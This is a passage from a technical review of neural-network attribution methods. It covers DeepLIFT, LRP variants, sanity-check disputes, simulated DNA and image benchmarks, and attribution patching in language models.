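DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, but its maps do respond to the output. The reason is in the way it treats weights. Suppose an input lies above its reference, with a weight of 3 to neuron A and −2 to neuron B. It raises A and lowers B, so its multiplier combines the multiplier for A's positive part with the multiplier for B's negative part:

m = 3 · m⁺(A) − 2 · m⁻(B)

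The negative weight moves a signal from the negative channel into the positive one and reverses its sign. If both multipliers on the right are 1, then m = 1. For another output, m⁻(B) might be 2, which gives m = −1. The theorem doesn't apply because of these negative terms.

To check this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the exchange between the channels, so that the positive channel used only positive weights and the negative channel only negative ones. The example then becomes m = 3 · m⁺(A), and B has no influence on it. The positive channel is a product of non-negative matrices. The negative channel multiplies matrices with no positive entries, but the product of any two of these is non-negative, so it should converge as well. In tests, this version was among the fastest to converge, although numerical errors spoiled its results in the first layers of ResNet-50.

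Both DeepLIFT rules use the same treatment of weights, so this success doesn't favour RevealCancel over Rescale.

The experiment shows that two separate channels need to exchange signals at every negative weight. But a short calculation shows that exchange alone isn't enough. Let p and n be the sizes of the positive and negative signals. With exchange, they combine at each layer as the two streams of a split network do. With W⁺ and W⁻ as in that network, but arranged for the backward direction, the sum and the difference one layer down are

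p′ + n′ = (W⁺ + W⁻)(p + n)

p′ − n′ = (W⁺ − W⁻)(p − n)

The sum of the positive and negative streams passes through a non-negative matrix at every layer, so it converges, while their difference passes through the network's signed weights and still depends on the output. The sum is the amount common to both streams and can swamp either one, which is why Zimmermann and Loho subtract part of it. Without exchange between the streams, the signed weights W⁺ − W⁻ never appear, and no later subtraction can recover the lost information.

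### Attempts to repair the maps

Several researchers had noticed that LRP maps barely change with the class and had proposed remedies. Sixt and colleagues examined the main remedies and found that none removed the convergence without a drawback.

**Larger α and β.** A rough calculation, which is not from their paper, suggests how much this can help. Since α − β = 1, the total relevance survives each layer, as it does under z-plus. If every layer has n equally active neurons and random, normally distributed weights, the gap between two relevance vectors with the same total shrinks at each layer by a factor of about

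√((π(α² + β²) − 1) / n)

With 256 neurons, this factor is 0.09 for z-plus, 0.24 for α = 2 and β = 1, and 0.71 for α = 5 and β = 4. The usual setting therefore delays the convergence by only a few layers. In practice, Sixt and colleagues found that with α = 5 and β = 4 the relevance converged less strongly in VGG-16 but still considerably in ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

Composite LRP uses the basic rule in the dense layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the resulting maps do change when the weights are random. But the relevance starts to converge as soon as it reaches the convolutional layers, so the dense layers can make a region of the map brighter or darker without changing the details inside it. On ResNet-50, even this coarse control is lost, because the network has only one dense layer and the averaging step before it passes the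 same vector back to every location. The last convolutional layers also work on a grid of only 7 by 7 locations, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix them.

Contrastive LRP makes one map for the chosen class and one for all the other classes together, scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive part. In the two-neuron example, the maps after five layers are (0.5725, 0.4275) and (0.5700, 0.4300). Their difference is (0.0024, −0.0024), and keeping the positive part leaves all the relevance on neuron 1. That is the correct neuron, but the result depends entirely on a quarter of one per cent of the relevance. This difference shrinks as the network gets wider and deeper, until rounding errors are just as large.

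Contrastive Excitation Backprop subtracts earlier, comparing the positive weights with the negative ones at the last dense layer. This makes the maps more sensitive to the class. But all the layers below still use z-plus, and Sixt and colleagues point out that the maps would become insensitive again in a network with more dense layers.

These tests did not include Relative Attributing Propagation, a method by Nam and colleagues that turns strong negative contributions into positive relevance, so the results can't show whether it has the same problem.

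### The dispute over randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), who include some of the inventors of LRP, gave the strongest reply to this kind of criticism. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they warn that people can overinterpret the random-weights test if they make it the main criterion for choosing a method.

Two kinds of test gave conflicting rankings of attribution methods. The first, run on three image classifiers, covered the highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. It fell further with Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP than with the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. In the second test, which randomised the weights, Guided Backprop did worse than the three gradient methods.

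This is partly because SSIM rewards noise. One factor in the index depends on how strongly two maps vary together, and it is close to zero for unrelated noise, so a method that returned random dots would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so Binder and colleagues argue that the test can't separate a method's response to the weights from the noise in its maps.

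Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the network is randomised from the top. The lower layers stay as they were, and if they don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can. Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, also preserve part of the original calculation. Strong activations tend to remain influential too. Under random weights, the researchers' formula gives a group of weak activations at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than a group of the same size that is at least ten times as strong.

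The test result can also depend on how researchers handle signs. The original test compared the absolute values of the scores. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients fails with absolute values but passes when the scores keep their signs.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM after randomisation or treat a low score as a sign of quality, but they don't refute Sixt and colleagues' main result. The theorem concerns the backward rule and doesn't depend on any similarity index, and the cosine test uses neither random weights nor SSIM. The test with a random class does use SSIM, but noise can only make two maps look less alike, so it can't explain why the maps for different classes were almost identical. Strong activations can't fully explain that either, because the basic LRP rule works with the same activations and did not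 converge. In their main text, Binder and colleagues mention Sixt and colleagues only in passing and don't discuss the theorem. They also accept the random-weights test as a valid yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map.

The results with blurred patches are also compatible with convergence. If a photograph contains one main object and a map always highlights that object, blurring the highlighted patches will damage the network's prediction whichever class the map is meant to explain. A fairer test would use photographs with two objects and produce a map for each object in turn.

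Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much the noise matters. Two of them had also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues. They averaged each map over 50 slightly disturbed copies of the image to remove much of the noise, and randomised the network from the input upwards so that the early layers did not stay intact. The gradient methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict, while z-plus and Guided Backprop scored almost the same. But the largest gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that this averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

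### Comparing paths instead of maps

*Playing the Network Backward* proposes comparing the backward calculations themselves. Its game, described above, sends random paths from the output down to the pixels. In two networks, these paths can run through entirely different neurons and still end at the same pixels, which makes the maps identical even though the calculations have nothing in common. The paper measures how far the calculations differ with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if both networks follow every path with the same probability and 1 if they have no path in common.

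As the layers of a trained network received random weights, this distance rose to about the distance between two independently randomised networks, which was between 0.94 and 1 depending on the network and the game. The alpha-beta maps changed much less on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. Their rank correlation before and after randomisation was 0.45, compared with roughly zero for the gradient. Some weights in the attention layers kept their trained values, which may have helped to preserve the maps.

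Such similarity can also have causes other than convergence. On VGG-16, LRP with a stabilised basic rule kept a correlation of 0.34, while the gradient kept 0.01. The basic rule doesn't converge, but it multiplies the gradient by the input, so the photograph is probably visible in both maps.

The distance is less sensitive than these results suggest. In the version of the game that corresponds to the alpha-beta rule, two photographs of the same class have a distance of 1.00 in a single trained VGG-16, so we learn very little from a distance of 1.00 after randomisation. The version for gradients is more informative, because the distance is 0.51 for two such photographs and 0.94 for two random networks.

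*Playing the Network Backward* states that the maps still fail even when the distance is large, and that the distance only shows where the dependence on the weights disappears, between the paths and their projection onto pixels. The distance also can't detect what z-plus loses by dropping negative contributions. It compares where the paths go but ignores the weights α and β, so it has the same value for z-plus as for a rule that keeps those contributions.

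## Experiments on simulated DNA and image classifiers

Hand calculations show what a method does with opposing signals, but not how often this matters in a trained network. Testing attributions on a trained network is hard because nobody knows the correct scores. Shrikumar and colleagues partly avoided this problem by simulating DNA sequences, so they knew which letters determined the right answer.

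### A task that needs two motifs

Certain proteins switch genes on and off by binding to short patterns of DNA letters, called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues simulated DNA containing the motifs of two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of a motif at random positions. The copies varied slightly, as real binding sites do. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither.

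The researchers trained one network on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence contains GATA1, whether it contains TAL1, and whether it contains both. The network had two convolutional layers, a step that averages each filter's activity over the whole sequence, and a fully connected layer. For each test sequence, they found the five stretches that most resembled each motif and added up the attribution inside each stretch. They wanted the scores to have five properties:

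- TAL1 motifs score high on the TAL1 task.
- TAL1 motifs score low on the GATA1 task.
- Closer matches to a motif score higher than weak ones.
- Both motifs score high on the joint task.
- On the joint task, a motif scores higher if the other motif is also present.

The first two also apply to GATA1, with the tasks exchanged.

Cancellation could hide a dependency only in the joint task, which needs both motifs, just as a minimum needs both inputs. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule all missed TAL1 in some sequences that contained both motifs, giving clear TAL1 motifs a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer removed these misses.

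Guided Backprop, multiplied by the input's difference from its reference, also had no misses. However, it gave TAL1 positive scores on the GATA1 task, where TAL1 is irrelevant, and its scores on the joint task were no higher when both motifs were present. A method that gives every motif a positive score on every task will have no misses, so a count of misses means little unless the method also avoids crediting irrelevant motifs.

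Guided Backprop and gradient times input also did poorly on the third property. Their scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength and then hardly rose for better matches, so a weak match could score too high. One test sequence happened to contain CAGTTG, which differs by one letter from CAGATG, the core of the TAL1 motif.

Using RevealCancel at every layer produced noisier scores than using it only on the fully connected layer, with Rescale on the convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the extra noise to convolutional filters that don't fire, since RevealCancel can pass scores back through them and Rescale doesn't. They offered this explanation after seeing that RevealCancel had worked well at every layer of a digit classifier, so the simulation was more a source of the idea to combine the rules than a test of it.

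The architecture also suits RevealCancel. Each convolution reads only a short stretch of DNA, and the motifs are at random positions, so the fully connected layer is probably the first to combine the evidence for GATA1 and TAL1 in most sequences. RevealCancel keeps positive and negative signals separate across only one nonlinearity, which may be enough here. But a network can learn the joint task without any conflict by adding the evidence for both motifs and subtracting a fixed threshold. The misses are therefore evidence about this trained network, and another network with the same accuracy might not have them.

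### Later tests on DNA

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* reports a rerun of the simulation, this time with Shapley values as the standard of correctness. The researchers estimated the Shapley value of every letter in 50 sequences, using about 800,000 rounds of random sampling per sequence, and measured how far the scores of faster methods were from these estimates. Among the backpropagation methods, the combination of Rescale and RevealCancel came closest.

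Earlier evidence that RevealCancel approximates Shapley values well came from a single neuron, where errors could not build up. This result covers a whole trained network, though a shallow one. It shows that RevealCancel gets closer to Shapley values than competing methods do, but not that Shapley values are the right target.

The benefit was much smaller on a more realistic benchmark. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2021) started from real DNA that is accessible to proteins in five types of cell. They used software to find the motifs and shuffled the letters around them, so each motif kept its natural position and neighbouring motifs. The negative examples contained motifs too, so a network had to learn which arrangements mattered.

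The researchers trained two networks for each cell type and ranked the letters of each sequence by the absolute size of their attributions. A good ranking puts the letters inside motifs ahead of the others. DeepLIFT did best overall, and using Rescale at every layer worked about as well as combining it with RevealCancel. The combination did slightly better on the less accurate of the two networks.

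The choice of reference made more difference. Averaging the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence consistently worked better than using a single fixed reference, and the benefit levelled off at about 20 copies. Two of the three researchers had helped create DeepLIFT, so they had no obvious reason to play down their own rule.

RevealCancel's advantage nearly disappeared, possibly because varying the references gives some of the same benefit. In the minimum network, for example, a different reference was enough to raise the Rescale score of i₁ from 0 to 1.5. The benchmark's measure may also be too coarse to show the advantage. It averages over 10,000 sequences per cell type and treats all motif letters alike, so recovering the second motif of a pair in a small share of sequences would hardly change the result.

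*Beyond Motif Localization* (2026) supports the second explanation. It compares five attribution methods on synthetic DNA with known rules, checking separately whether the scores fall on the motifs and whether the signed scores fit the logic of the rule. Methods that located the motifs well still did poorly on the logic when a rule required several motifs together or depended on context. A method can therefore do well on a benchmark that checks only location and still get the joint rule wrong.

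Prakash and colleagues also give an example of how a simple simulation can mislead. An earlier study had tested a method based on GradCAM on sequences with a planted TAL1 motif, and recommended it. GradCAM gives each convolutional filter a single weight, the average of its gradient over all positions. On the more realistic data the method did poorly, especially on the network with short filters in its first layer. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this weakness didn't show on the simple task because a single filter could recognise the six-letter core of TAL1, so the network never had to combine filters.

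They also found that integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input, the method whose faults it is meant to correct. Integrated gradients evaluates the network on mixtures of two DNA sequences, in which a position may be half A and half G. No such mixtures appeared in training, and the network's output on them was erratic, sometimes moving away from its final value before returning to it. This source of error is unrelated to opposing signs, so DeepLIFT's better results than integrated gradients on DNA don't necessarily show that separating positive and negative signals helps.

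### Turning one digit into another

For natural images, researchers usually don't know which pixels should matter, but they can test a method by removing the pixels it ranks highest and seeing how the network responds. Shrikumar and colleagues did this with handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, using a convolutional network that was right 99.2% of the time.

The researchers asked which pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the 8. A large positive difference means that the pixel supports "8" more than the target digit. They erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with the largest difference and erasing only pixels with a positive difference. They did this for 1,000 images.

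They measured success by the change in log-odds between the two digits, where the log-odds are

log(probability of target / probability of original)

Suppose the network first gives "8" a probability of 0.98 and "3" a probability of 0.01. The log-odds of "3" against "8" are ln(0.01/0.98) = −4.6. If erasing pixels changes the probabilities to 0.3 for "8" and 0.6 for "3", the log-odds rise by 5.3 to ln 2 = 0.7. For a network that ends in a softmax, this rise equals the change in the difference between the two digits' pre-softmax outputs, so the other eight digits don't affect it.

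RevealCancel produced larger changes than the other backpropagation methods. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using ten steps instead of five made no difference. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that saturation and thresholds cause few problems on this dataset. So RevealCancel's lead probably doesn't come from measuring finite differences, which integrated gradients also does in a way. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse, and those two rules differ only in how they treat the signs at a nonlinearity. Of the experiments on trained networks, this comparison gives the clearest evidence that separating the signs can help.

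But the log-odds can change just as much when the erased image looks like neither digit. Suppose the network gives "8" a probability of 0.001, "3" a probability of 0.002 and "5" nearly all the rest. The log-odds are again ln 2 and the change is again 5.3, even though the network now classifies the image as a 5. The test therefore shows that a method found pixels that favour one digit over the other, but not that erasing them turned the 8 into a 3.

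Digits are also unusually well suited to tests that erase pixels. Black is the normal background in MNIST, and an 8 without part of its left side looks like a 3. Photographs have no standard background colour that can replace erased pixels.

### Split streams on photographs

Zimmermann and Loho tested the split-stream methods on photographs with a larger set of measures. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and photographs of 50 kinds of object with a mask that marks every pixel of the object. They chose settings on 50 images and reported results on another 566. Three of their measures matter most here:

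- The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.
- Pixel flipping replaces pixels with the image's mean, 112 at a time from the highest score down, and measures how far the output for the class falls. A higher value means a faster fall.
- Maximum sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. A lower value means a more stable map.

The table gives some of their results for VGG-16. SplitCAM is the split-stream version of LayerCAM. The pixel flipping values cover the first 20% of pixels.

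| Method on VGG-16 | Pointing game | Pixel flipping | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, late layer | 0.938 | 1.590 | 0.456 |
| SplitCAM, middle layer | 0.836 | 2.404 | 1.012 |
| SplitLRP | 0.871 | 1.473 | 0.282 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.887 | 2.091 | 0.375 |
| LayerCAM, middle layer | 0.798 | 2.474 | 2.656 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.797 | 1.851 | 1.069 |
| Random scores | 0.458 | 1.585 | not given |

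SplitCAM's lead in the pointing game is about 29 of the 566 photographs, which is probably more than chance. But on ResNet-18 it scored 0.972 against LayerCAM's 0.971, a difference of less than one photograph. In pixel flipping, ordinary methods beat the split methods on both networks. LayerCAM was slightly ahead on VGG-16, and Guided Backprop scored 1.757 on ResNet-18, against 1.447 for the best split method.

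The version of SplitCAM that best locates the object does no better than random scores in pixel flipping. Over the first 5% of pixels it does worse, at 0.165 against 0.203. The test may explain this as much as the method does, because random scores scatter the replaced pixels across the photograph, and the resulting speckle may disturb the network more than a neat grey patch does. Even so, this test provides no evidence that the prediction depends on the pixels SplitCAM ranks highest.

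Zimmermann and Loho write in their abstract that the methods improve on the state of the art for both networks in all categories of measure: faithfulness, localisation and robustness. For VGG-16 this is true if leading on one measure per category is enough and different versions of the method can lead in different categories. SplitCAM on the middle layer, for instance, leads on selectivity, another measure of how fast the output falls. For ResNet-18 the claim is false even by this standard, because GradCAM has the most stable maps, with a maximum sensitivity of 0.131 against 0.187 for the best split method. In the body of the paper, Zimmermann and Loho acknowledge that no method does well on everything.

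Unequal tuning also complicates the comparison. For every split method and several of the baselines, Zimmermann and Loho tried each layer of the network and kept the versions that ranked best for localisation and for pixel flipping, but they ran integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and some others with default settings at a single layer. The split methods also had more settings to choose from, including which stream to read. Zimmermann and Loho rightly chose the versions on separate images, but trying more versions of a method still raises the chance of finding a good one. The choice of layer matters a great deal, as SplitCAM's two rows in the table are further apart in pixel flipping than SplitCAM and LayerCAM are on the same middle layer, although the two rows also differ in a few smaller settings.

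### What happens without subtraction

A better-controlled experiment in the same paper changes only the stabiliser's α, from 0.5 to 0. An α of 0.5 gives a multiple of the ordinary gradient, while an α of 0 subtracts nothing. The table shows SplitGrad, which uses only the gradients, at a late layer of VGG-16.

| α | Pointing game | Maximum sensitivity | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.898 | 0.616 | 1.527 |
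| 0.45 | 0.906 | 0.607 | 1.534 |
| 0.40 | 0.947 | 0.440 | 1.581 |
| 0.35 | 0.956 | 0.238 | 1.448 |
| 0.30 | 0.889 | 0.334 | 1.317 |
| 0 | 0.401 | 0.028 | 1.247 |

Without subtraction, the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object less often than a random pixel would (0.401 against 0.458), yet the map is by far the most stable. Both results probably have the same cause. The amount common to both streams is the same for every photograph, and unless it is subtracted, it can outweigh the part that depends on the image. A map that barely responds to the image will also barely respond to noise in it. A method that returned the same map every time would have a perfect stability score, so stability counts in a method's favour only if the map is also informative.

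The results in the middle of the table are more encouraging for split streams. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.35 raises the pointing score from 0.898 to 0.956 and makes the maps more stable. The layer and the formula stay the same, so the common amount must carry useful information about where the object is. That fits the argument for keeping signals that would otherwise cancel. However, pixel flipping improves only slightly as α falls, and by α = 0.35 it is worse than at 0.5.

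Unlike SplitGrad, SplitCAM still has a pointing score of 0.855 at α = 0, presumably because it multiplies the gradients by the activations, which depend on the photograph. Its score at α = 0.3 is 0.613, lower than at either 0 or 0.35, so the effect of α is less regular than it appears from SplitGrad's scores alone. Anyone applying these methods to another network would have to tune α again.

### Signed and unsigned weights

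Positive and negative contributions can also cancel between the steps of an integration path. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, modify integrated gradients to reduce noise. Their method, ERIG, also moves from a black image to the photograph in small steps. At each step it takes the change in the output and divides it among the pixels, using the weights

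wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i and τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Squaring removes the sign of the gradient, so a pixel gets the same weight whether brightening it would raise or lower the output. A pixel's score can still be negative if it has large weights at steps where the output falls.

In an appendix, the researchers compare this with a version that multiplies each weight by the sign of the pixel's gradient. Suppose the output rises by 2 at each of four steps, and two pixels have a weight of 0.01 throughout. Pixel A, on the object, has a positive gradient at every step, while pixel B, in the background, has gradients that alternate in sign. Without signs, both pixels score 4 · 0.01 · 2 = 0.08. With signs, A still scores 0.08, but B scores 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. The signed version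 doesn't satisfy summation-to-delta, since its weights no longer add up to 1.

The researchers tested both versions on six image classifiers. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the map and the object's mask, divided by the total area the two cover. Accuracy is the share of pixels the map correctly assigns to object or background. The researchers average both measures over many cut-offs for turning scores into a mask. Insertion measures how quickly the network's confidence returns as pixels reappear in order of score, and deletion measures how much confidence remains as they disappear. A good map has high insertion and low deletion.

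| Network | Weights | Overlap | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | unsigned | 0.162 | 0.658 | 0.489 | 0.327 |
| ResNet101 | signed | 0.251 | 0.524 | 0.311 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Base | unsigned | 0.120 | 0.705 | 0.693 | 0.490 |
| ViT-Base | signed | 0.184 | 0.513 | 0.412 | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet | unsigned | 0.109 | 0.598 | 0.452 | 0.456 |
| EfficientNet | signed | 0.227 | 0.510 | 0.411 | 0.714 |

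The other three networks show the same pattern. On all six, restoring the signs increases the maps' overlap with the object but worsens their insertion and deletion scores. It also makes the maps less stable, by a factor of 2 to 7 on two networks and roughly 10 to 100 on the other four, because a tiny change in the image can flip the sign of a small gradient.

Myana and colleagues attribute the trade-off to cancellation. They argue that object pixels tend to push the output in the same direction along the whole path, while background pixels push it one way and then the other, so cancellation removes scores from the background. But a pixel whose effect changes direction along the path can still affect the output for the finished photograph. The signed map gives such a pixel a score near zero, even though the deletion test shows that the network responds to it. They call the unsigned map a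 map of sensitivity and the signed one a map of coherence.

The large, consistent loss in insertion and deletion supports the second half of this explanation. The first half is less well supported. If cancellation mainly cleared the background, accuracy should have risen, but it fell to about 0.5 on every network.

Another possible reason for the greater overlap is that the signed map marks more pixels, both on and off the object. A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests this could explain much of the gain. A method in the same comparison that marks almost no pixels has an accuracy of 0.63 on ResNet101, so the objects must cover about 37% of the images. A map of random values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would then have an accuracy of 0.50 and an overlap of roughly 0.24, or slightly less if object sizes vary a lot. The signed map has 0.52 and 0.25. On ViT-Base, the random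 map would get about 0.50 and 0.21, and the signed map has 0.51 and 0.18.

The unsigned version has a drawback that none of these scores measures. At each step, every pixel's share has the same sign as the change in the output. If the output rises all the way from the black image to the photograph, every pixel gets a positive attribution, including any that held the output down. The deletion test rewards finding influential pixels, so this method can do well on it while revealing little about which pixels counted against the class.

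### A sharper alpha-beta rule

*Playing the Network Backward* also adapts its game version of the alpha-beta rule and tests it on the transformer ViT-B/16. A "temperature" of 1 gives the exact rule, and lowering the temperature makes the players favour the largest contributions more strongly. The tuned version also reduces attention to parts of the image whose influence is sensitive to noise.

The table gives results on 565 photographs. Attribution localisation is the share of the total score that lies on the object. Pixel flipping here measures how much of the output remains, so lower is better. Zimmermann and Loho use the opposite convention. LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP is designed for transformers. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for patches of the image.

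| Method on ViT-B/16 | Attribution localisation | Pointing game | Pixel flipping | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| Game, exact alpha-beta rule | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 |

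The tuned game puts more of its score on the object than any baseline, and the difference is statistically significant. The game also did better on a second collection of photographs, Pascal VOC, where it scored 0.459 against 0.413 for the best baseline. This result is more convincing because the researchers retuned the baselines for Pascal VOC but kept the game's settings from the first collection. The game also led on VGG-16, by 0.685 to 0.613, and narrowly on ResNet-50, by 0.719 to 0.711.

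The improvement in localisation comes from concentrating the paths. With the other tuned settings held fixed, localisation falls from 0.723 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.461 at a temperature of 1. The improvement isn't evidence that keeping the signs apart helps, because the exact alpha-beta rule separates positive and negative contributions at each neuron in the same way and scores only 0.509, well below LRP-γ.

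Concentration also has drawbacks. The tuned version does worse at pixel flipping than the exact rule and is more than four times as sensitive to noise. Even a version tuned for pixel flipping scored only 6.78, behind both LRP-γ and AttnLRP. According to the paper, an attribution can match a human's outline of the object without being faithful to the network, and sharper paths can leave out evidence the network uses elsewhere in the picture.

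KernelSHAP's lead in the pointing game depended on how the test handled ties. KernelSHAP assigns the same score to every pixel in a patch, so many pixels tie for the highest score, and the test counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. When the researchers instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

### What each kind of test can detect

An erasure test would not detect the failure that RevealCancel was designed to correct, which is overlooking one of two necessary inputs. In the minimum network at (3, 2), erasing either i₁ or i₂ lowers the output from 2 to 0. The scores (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) therefore all get the same result, whichever input is erased first.

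The omission would show up in a test that keeps inputs instead of erasing them. If we keep every input with a nonzero score and set the others to zero, the scores (0, 2) leave an output of min(0, 2) = 0, while (1, 1) leaves the full output of 2. Insertion tests are similar, but they usually add all the inputs in order of score. With only two inputs, the output is 0 after the first and 2 after the second in either order, so these tests can't tell the methods apart either. RevealCancel's success on digits shows that it ranks pixels well for erasing, but this is only indirect evidence that it finds inputs that other methods miss.

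Localisation tests have a different weakness, which is that a higher score doesn't mean a method has recovered more of what the network uses. They compare a map with a person's judgement of where the object is, so a map that traced the object's outline would get a perfect score without using the network. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight some water, and its score will be lower for it. The tests are still useful to someone who wants to find objects, and they can identify a map that no longer corresponds to the image, such as SplitGrad's at α = 0.

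Tests with planted motifs come closest to addressing the original question, because the researcher knows that the joint task requires both GATA1 and TAL1. But the researcher knows only how the labels arose, not how the network predicts them. If the network has learned to rely on GATA1 alone for some sequences, a score of zero for TAL1 is correct for those sequences, but the test counts it as a miss.

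Simulated DNA makes it easy to check whether a motif with a score of zero still affects the prediction. Replacing a TAL1 motif with random letters gives another ordinary sequence, unlike replacing parts of a photograph with grey pixels, which gives the network an unnatural input. If the network's output on the joint task falls after the replacement, the prediction depended on TAL1, and a score of zero for the motif hid that dependency.

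## Cancellation between paths inside language models

Researchers who study language models also test a network by replacing one internal component and running it again. Because a large model has billions of these components, they estimate most of the effects from gradients. These estimates can miss a component whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

### Swapping one activation at a time

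Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each position.

Activation patching measures how much one component, such as a head or a neuron, matters to one prediction. It needs two similar prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, gave a model the city Barcelona and asked for the country, then did the same with Beijing. They ran the model on the Barcelona prompt but replaced one component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt. If L is the loss, here the negative log probability of "Spain", the effect of component n is

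I(n) = L(Barcelona prompt, n swapped) − L(Barcelona prompt)

This applies the removal test from the minimum network to an internal activation, with the second prompt as the reference. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes the opposite swap, which puts one activation from the first prompt into a run on the second to test whether that component alone is enough to restore the answer.

Every swap takes a forward pass. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching replaces the swap with a linear estimate:

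Î(n) = (n on the Beijing prompt − n on the Barcelona prompt) · ∂L/∂n

The gradient comes from the Barcelona prompt. Two forward passes give all the activations and one backward pass all the gradients, so three passes produce an estimate for every component. Nanda calculates that for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this method is about 30,000 times faster than patching.

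The formula is gradient times input with a different reference, so it has the same weaknesses. Nanda finds that it works decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones. Nanda and Kramár and colleagues recommend it as a first filter, to rank components by the size of the estimate before patching the top ones to check them. False negatives are the more serious error, because a component that ranks too low may never be tested, while one that ranks too high wastes only one forward pass.

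Researchers still use attribution to find candidates and then patching to test them. For example, *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses integrated gradients to find the tokens through which a suggestion in the prompt influences a model's reasoning, then tests those tokens by activation patching.

### Direct and indirect effects

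Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. All later layers read this total, and the model computes its prediction from the final value. A component therefore has a direct effect on the prediction, through what it adds to the total, and an indirect effect, through how later layers respond to that addition.

Suppose that swapping a neuron has a direct effect of +5.0 on the loss and an indirect effect of −4.9, so the true total is 0.1. The indirect path runs through more nonlinear functions, where a linear estimate is less accurate. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 2% too large in magnitude, it is −4.998, and the estimated total is 5.0 − 4.998 = 0.002, a fiftieth of the true value. If most other neurons have effects below 0.01, this error moves the neuron from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

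An error of 2% in the other direction gives 0.198, which is also wrong, but the neuron would still rank high enough for someone to patch it. An error of 3% in the first direction gives −0.047, which has the wrong sign.

In the minimum network, the two paths cancel exactly and a small change in i₁ has no effect. In the language model, by contrast, the gradient may be correct for a tiny change, but the swap is a large change, and a small relative error in one large term is enough to hide the total.

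### Blocking one layer at a time

Kramár and colleagues propose a correction called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that would flow through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. Each pass gives a new estimate for every component. With L layers, the final score is

(1 / (L − 1)) · Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

where the sum runs over all L layers. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking a component's own layer cuts it off from the output, which always gives zero.

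Take a model with 11 layers in which the neuron's whole indirect effect passes through one later layer:

| Blocked layer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The neuron's own layer | 0 |
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 5.0 |
| Each of the other nine layers | 0.002 |

The estimates add up to 5.018, and dividing by 10 gives a score of 0.50. This is 250 times the original estimate, so the neuron would now be tested. The score still doesn't match the total effect of 0.1 or the direct effect of 5.0. In a model with 36 layers, the same effects would give a score of 0.14. If the indirect path ran through two later layers in succession, blocking either layer would remove the path, and the score in the 11-layer model would double to 1.0.

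The scores can even rank neurons in the wrong order. A neuron with a direct effect of 0.3 and no indirect effect scores exactly 0.3, so it ranks below the first neuron although its true effect is three times as large. A neuron whose paths cancel completely would also score about 0.50. The score is useful for deciding what to patch, and patching then measures the effect.

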